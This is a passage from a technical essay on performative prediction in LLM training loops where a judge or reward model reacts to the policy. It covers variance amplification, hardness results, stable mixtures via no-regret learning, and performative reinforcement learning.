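Feedback of 0.9 multiplies the variance by ten, although the judge is no noisier than before. The developer can bring the variance back to 0.005 by cutting the step size to 0.001, but an error then takes 10,000 steps to fade, compared with 100 without feedback. Averaging ten times as many samples per step also works. Either way, an error takes a hundred times as many samples to fade as it would without feedback, as in the first section's bound for ρ = 0.9. If the judge instead pushes against the policy's habits, the feedback adds to the pull, and the variance falls to 0.0027 at c = 1.9.

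If errors carry over, so that each step's error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous step's, the long-run variance rises from 0.005 to 0.087 without feedback and from 0.05 to 0.94 with feedback of 0.9.

Feedback amplifies bias too. A constant error b in the update moves the resting point by b/c, so feedback of 0.9 makes the shift ten times as large as it would be without feedback. Smaller steps and larger batches do not reduce this shift.

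When a learner has many parameters, the amplification of noise depends on the direction in which they move. *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy, 2022) derives the limiting distribution of the average of all the learner's parameter values when step sizes shrink over time. In one of its examples, the data for each of two parameters follow the other parameter with strength ρ. At ρ = 0.9, the variance is 100 times that of a problem without feedback when both parameters move together, but 0.28 times when they move in opposite directions. A developer who monitors one average score might therefore miss the direction in which the policy is least stable.

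Cutler and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, no other method can beat this averaged learner in the worst case over small changes to the problem. So momentum, for example, cannot remove the amplification. Doing better would require further assumptions about how the data respond to the learner. In a judge loop, the developer can also weaken the feedback by making the judge less dependent on the policy.

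## Guarantees that drop the sensitivity assumption

The guarantees that lead to a single stable policy all limit the strength of the feedback, requiring either ρ < 1 or ε_r < τ. If a judge reacts too strongly to meet either condition, replacing repeated retraining with a cleverer method may not help. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient method for the general problem is unlikely to exist.

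### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

For convex losses, as the first section noted, any finite sensitivity is enough for a stable model to exist, but finding it is difficult. PPAD is a class of problems like this, in which a solution must exist but nobody knows a fast way to find it. The usual picture is a network of one-way roads in which every junction has at most one road in and one road out. A traveller who starts at a junction with no road in can never return to a junction already visited, so the route must end. But the network may have far more junctions than any computer could visit.

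A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. That class includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard even when ρ is only slightly above 1, the loss is squared error and the data are a linear function of the model's parameters plus a constant. Their basic construction starts with another hard problem, which is to find a point where F(θ) = θ for a function F that maps the parameter range to itself. It turns this into a retraining problem by letting each deployed θ produce the outcome 0.99θ + 0.01F(θ). Under squared error, retraining returns this outcome, so a model is stable only if F(θ) = θ. If F has Lipschitz constant 5, ρ is at most 0.99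 + 0.05 = 1.04.

The disguise also shrinks errors by a factor of 100, so the developer must find the stable model much more accurately than the original problem required. Hardness therefore begins closer to ρ = 1 when the developer demands more accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.001, some problems with ρ no higher than about 1.07 are hard. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that works when ρ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly the fourth power of the accuracy. Stronger regularisation would lower ρ, but they warn that it can remove the meaningful equilibria.

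These are worst-case results for problems with many parameters. If a single quantity, such as the share of long answers under a gradually blended rubric, summarises the loop and responds continuously, a developer can find its stable value by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the data respond discontinuously, a stable model may not exist.

### Stable mixtures and regret

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by letting the developer deploy a random mixture of several models. The mixture is stable if no single alternative has a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Their theorem places no condition on the distribution map, so the map may jump anywhere. Jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. In Wisconsin's public schools, for example, a student's likelihood of graduating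 jumps at the predicted score below which the school intervenes.

The theorem uses a concept from online learning, where a learner chooses a model θₜ in each round and an adversary, having seen θₜ, chooses the loss ℓₜ. After T rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret_T = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σ ℓₜ(θ).

An algorithm has no regret if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, whatever the adversary does, so that its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

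In a performative problem, the environment replaces the adversary. The learner deploys θₜ, one data point zₜ arrives from D(θₜ), and the loss for that round is ℓ(zₜ; θ). By the theorem, if the loss is bounded and the algorithm's choices depend only on past data, then a uniformly random choice among θ₁, …, θ_T is stable to within Regret_T/T, in expectation over the sampled data.

To prove it, fix any alternative model θ′. Let cₜ be the learner's loss in round t minus the loss of θ′ on the same data point, and let c̄ₜ be the average of cₜ over data from D(θₜ).

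1. The mixture's average loss exceeds that of θ′ by the mean of the c̄ₜ, because each θₜ produces its own data.
2. The total of the sampled differences cₜ is at most Regret_T, because θ′ cannot beat the best model in hindsight.
3. Once the past has determined θₜ, the point zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so cₜ − c̄ₜ has an expected value of zero. Errors with this property form a martingale difference sequence, and their total also has an expected value of zero.
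4. The mean of the c̄ₜ is therefore at most Regret_T/T in expectation.

The older proof needed the sensitivity ε to bound the difference between D(θ) and D(θ′). This proof compares both models on the same data in every round, so it does not need ε.

The speed of convergence follows from known regret bounds. Suppose the loss gradient is never longer than M and any two permitted models are at most W apart. After T rounds, gradient descent that redeploys after every data point then has a stability gap of at most 1.5MW/√T for convex losses and M²(1 + log T)/(2γT) for γ-strongly convex ones. With all the constants equal to 1, these bounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 after 22,500 rounds for convex losses and about 340 for strongly convex ones.

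The expectation in the theorem averages over possible training runs. Farina and Perdomo also prove a version that holds for an individual run with high probability, but it adds a term that is smaller than the loss only when the number of rounds is well above the number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters would need billions of rounds.

### The alternating example again

In the earlier example, a low θ makes the outcome 1 and a high θ makes it 0, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and each model has a loss of 1 on its own data. The fixed choice θ = 1/2 would have had an average loss of 0.25 over the same rounds, so plain retraining has a regret of 0.75 per round.

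Farina and Perdomo change one thing, which is that each new model trains on the data from all rounds so far. For squared error, the new θ is then the average of all past outcomes. If the outcome at exactly 1/2 is 1, the models run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. The uniform mixtures over these models have the following stability gaps:

| Rounds | Latest data only | Data from all rounds | Theoretical bound for all rounds |
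|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.235 | 0.385 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The model θ = 1/2 is not stable by itself, because it always produces an outcome of 1, and retraining on that outcome returns θ = 1. The mixture is nearly stable because half of its models equal 1/2 and the other half are just above it, so together they produce both outcomes equally often. In this example the mixture also approaches the performative optimum, but stable solutions do not always do so. Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which they have the highest possible loss.

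Something similar happens with the rubric that rewards detail when at most half of the answers are long and brevity otherwise. Suppose that answers of the favoured kind score 1 and the others score 0. Retraining alternates between all long and all short answers. A random choice between these two policies is not stable, because each scores 0 under the rubric it induces, while any fixed policy would average 0.5 over the two rubrics. A random choice between a policy with 49% long answers and one with 51% is nearly stable, because each scores 0.49.

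In their best-performing setup, Wolf and colleagues also trained on preference data pooled from every round. The theorem gives a reason to expect pooling to steady a loop, but it does not explain their result, because their reward models were neural networks with non-convex losses.

The proof extends to several learners. If the policy and the reward model are each trained with a no-regret algorithm on their own loss, the uniform mixture over the policy and reward model pairs from all rounds is stable for both. The developer has to draw whole pairs, for example using the policy from round 40 with the reward model from round 40.

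### Fewer deployments and a way back to one model

Gradient descent may need thousands of deployments to find a stable mixture. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to about d·log(1/accuracy) for a model with d parameters and a convex loss, again for any distribution map.

Their algorithm deploys a model, collects a batch of its data and computes the average gradient. Because the loss is convex, any model that does better on those data lies on one side of a flat surface through the deployed model. The algorithm discards the other side, picks a new model from the remaining region and repeats. Once that region is small enough, for any alternative model there is at least one deployed model that it can't beat by much on the deployed model's own data. The algorithm then calculates the probabilities for the mixture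 without further deployments.

For d = 10 parameters and an accuracy of 0.001, d·log(1/accuracy) is about 69, before constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The bound for gradient descent with M = W = 1 is 2.25 million rounds. With a billion parameters, the formula gives about 7 billion deployments, so the method helps only when the learner has few parameters. Farina and Perdomo prove a matching lower bound for accuracies finer than roughly 1/d, so the rate cannot be improved much in that range.

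The September paper also shows that if the loss and the distribution map meet the older theory's conditions and ρ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single model that is stable to the same accuracy. This works even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail.

The averaging result requires a slightly stronger form of stability, which the paper's algorithm provides when each batch is large enough. One of the paper's examples shows why the stronger form is needed. The loss is half the squared error, the outcome is always two thirds of the deployed θ, and the mixture deploys θ = 0 a quarter of the time and θ = 1 otherwise. No single alternative beats this mixture, so it is exactly stable. But ρ is 2/3, and the only stable model is θ = 0. The averaged model, θ = 0.75, produces an outcome of 0.5, so retraining would change it. A stable mixture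 can therefore be far from the stable model even when feedback is weak.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the deployed policy can change the transitions between states as well as the rewards. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies mixtures of policies in this setting and finds that randomising is no longer a complete solution. The paper considers tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state.

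A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would earn a higher total reward in the environments that the mixture's policies produce. Local stability is a weaker condition that compares policies state by state, weighting each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, not by how often the alternative would. A single policy is locally stable if, in the environment it produces, shifting its probabilities slightly towards any other policy brings no first-order gain in reward. This adapts Li and Wai's zero-gradient condition to probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so a policy that always takes the best action can be locally stable even though its gradient is not zero.

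Mandal trains the policy with Hedge, an algorithm that multiplies the probability of each action by e^(η·Q) in every round, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Q is the expected total discounted reward under the policy after taking that action, and η is a step size. If the step in each state is proportional to how often the policy visits that state, the uniform mixture of the policies from all T rounds approaches local stability at a rate of 1/√T, with no assumption about how the rewards or transitions respond to the policy.

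Sometimes no mixture is globally stable. In one of Mandal's examples, a policy must survive a series of steps and has two actions at each. One action is always safe and the other is fatal with some probability, and the environment assigns these roles in whichever way is worse for the deployed policy. With ten steps and a 20% risk, a policy that chooses at random at each step survives 35% of the time, and no policy in his class does better. A policy that always takes the same action survives with certainty under one assignment and 11% of the time under the other, an average of 55%. So whatever mixture the developer uses, at least one of these two constant policies would have done better in the environments the mixture faced, though neither would keep that advantage once deployed.

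To limit this problem, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities always stay within a summed absolute distance Δ_P of some fixed reference. They may jump freely within that range. Hedge without the visit weights then gives a global stability gap of at most

√(log A / (2T)) / (1 − discount factor)² + discount factor × Δ_P / (1 − discount factor)³,

where A is the number of actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. More training shrinks the first term. The second is a floor that remains.

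### Judges that change only the rewards

The formula has no constant for how the rewards respond to the policy, so a judge that changes only the rewards should leave the floor at zero, and the proof confirms this. For a fixed alternative policy, let vₜ(s) be how often it would visit state s in round t's environment, and let aₜ(s) be the advantage of its choice there over the deployed policy's choice. The stability gap is proportional to the average over rounds of Σₛ vₜ(s)·aₜ(s).

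Hedge bounds the total of aₜ(s) over all rounds in each state separately, for any sequence of rewards within the range. If the transitions never change, the weight vₜ(s) is the same in every round, so the per-state bounds combine into a bound on the whole sum. If the transitions change, the weights vary, and the floor accounts for that variation.

When a judge scores a single finished response, the transitions are fixed, so the policy approaches global stability no matter how abruptly the developer edits the rubric. Treating the whole response as a single action also sets the discount factor to zero, which simplifies the bound to √(log A / (2T)).

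The number of possible responses is still a problem. For 1,000-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000, log A is about 11,500, and reaching a gap of 0.05 takes about 2.3 million rounds. But the proof also works if Hedge starts from the reference model instead of a uniform distribution over responses, and then the KL divergence between the alternative policy and the reference model replaces log A. If the developer compares the mixture only with policies within 10 nats of the reference model, 2,000 rounds are enough to reach the same gap.

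When a judge comments on an agent's work between steps, the comments become part of the agent's context and so determine its next state. If a rubric revision changes the comments, it changes the transitions as well as the rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, the floor is 900 times Δ_P, while the highest possible total reward is 10. The bound is then informative only if Δ_P is below about 0.011, meaning that revisions shift no more than about half a percent of the probability from one comment to another. A developer can avoid the floor by withholding the comments until the agent has finished.

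The true floor may be much lower than this bound. In the survival example, Δ_P is 0.2 and the gap at a discount factor of 0.9 is at least 0.7. Mandal proves another lower bound that is proportional to Δ_P, but it applies only to learners that see few episodes, for example 83 when there are 20 actions and Δ_P is 0.1.

The survival example also depends on the policy having no memory. A policy that tosses a coin once and then repeats the same action survives 55% of the time under either assignment, which matches the average of the constant policies. A language-model agent could do this because its context records its earlier actions, so in principle it need not face a floor. The probability that an agent reaches a given context is the probability of its own choices times the probability of the environment's replies. For a fixed alternative policy, the first factor is the same in every round.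 If Hedge weights each context by the probability of the replies alone, the argument for fixed transitions works again. This approach adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for games such as poker, and is not part of Mandal's paper. The resulting bound is too weak to use because there are so many possible contexts.

### What a trainer must still supply

The new theorems replace the limit on sensitivity with four demands on the training procedure.

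These guarantees still require a convex loss, and randomising cannot compensate for a non-convex one. In a counterexample from Farina and Perdomo's September paper, the outcome z always equals the deployed θ in [0, 1], and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Every model has the highest possible loss on its own data, and every mixture of models has a stability gap of at least 1/4. Tabular policies meet the convexity requirement because a policy's expected reward is linear in its response probabilities. Neural networks do not, because their loss is not convex in their weights.

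Training only the last layer does meet the condition. For the self-rewarding model with a linear softmax layer, the original theorem required a penalty above 100, and that penalty limited the model's parameters to a range of 0.02. The new theorem requires no penalty and allows the model to grade greedily. The model's gradients have a length of at most 2, so if its parameter set has diameter 20, gradient descent brings the mixture within 0.1 nats per token of stability after at most 360,000 rounds.

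Training the policy fully against the latest judge in each round is not a no-regret update, as the alternation between long and short answers shows. Hedge is a no-regret update that, in each round, chooses the policy that maximises the average score minus a KL penalty with weight 1/η, where η is the step size. This is the familiar KL penalty, except that it is measured from the previous round's policy instead of a fixed reference model. For the 2,000 rounds in the earlier calculation, the best step size is 0.2, so the penalty weight is 5.

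The same policy results from training on the summed scores of all judges so far, with a penalty of the same weight for moving away from the starting model. In the example with long and short answers, Hedge with η = 0.1 alternates between shares of 50% and 52.5%, and its stability gap is 0.0125.

This calculation assumes that the developer knows every response's average score in every round. Mandal's version for sampled data estimates the value of every action in every state, which is impossible when the actions are whole responses. Ordinary policy gradient training uses only the responses that the policy generates, and no regret bound covers it when the policy is a deep network.

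The guarantee applies to a checkpoint drawn at random from all rounds, whereas developers usually release the last or the best one. A developer can get the same expected result without storing every checkpoint by picking a round at random before training and stopping there. But any one draw may be a poor policy, particularly if it comes from an early round.

Mandal explicitly assumes that the environment, here the judge, reacts to the drawn policy, and does not consider environments that react to the mixture. This condition affects how often the developer should draw. Suppose the developer draws between the policies with 49% and 51% long answers separately for each response. The outputs then contain 50% long answers, so the rubric always rewards detail. The mixture earns 0.5, while a policy that writes only long answers would earn 1. If the developer instead draws one policy for a whole round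 and sets the rubric from that policy's outputs, the rubric alternates and the mixture is nearly stable.

### Judges that change by the calendar

Replacing the judge on a schedule breaks the fixed-map assumption. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. Their proof also covers scheduled replacements, because the distribution may differ from round to round. The martingale argument is unchanged, since each round's data are still drawn fresh given a known θₜ.

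The conclusion is weaker, though. It bounds the average loss of the sequence of models the developer actually deployed by that of the best single model on the same data, plus Regret_T/T. With a fixed map, the developer can later draw a saved model and expect the same response as before, but after a swap, the new judge may never have scored that model.

An algorithm can also satisfy the bound while performing poorly under the current judge. Suppose a judge gives answer A 0.7 and answer B 0.6 for 100 rounds, and its replacement reverses the scores for the next 100. Hedge with a step size of 0.2 starts at an even split and raises the share of A to 88%, then takes the whole second period to return to 50%. Over all 200 rounds, its total score is within 0.04 of the total for either answer alone, so it has almost no regret. But under the second judge it averages 0.63, while an even split would average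 0.65 and B alone would average 0.7.

A bound for the period after a swap depends on how much probability the policy still gives to the responses that the new judge prefers. If the share of B had fallen to one in a million before the swap, Hedge would need about 690 rounds to bring it back to a half. A KL penalty towards the reference model prevents shares this small, which shortens the recovery. Training only on the newest judge's scores would adapt immediately, but it removes the protection against cycles when the judge also reacts to the policy. If the developer knows that a change was scheduled, and so not caused by the policy, dropping the old judge's scores at that point is safe.
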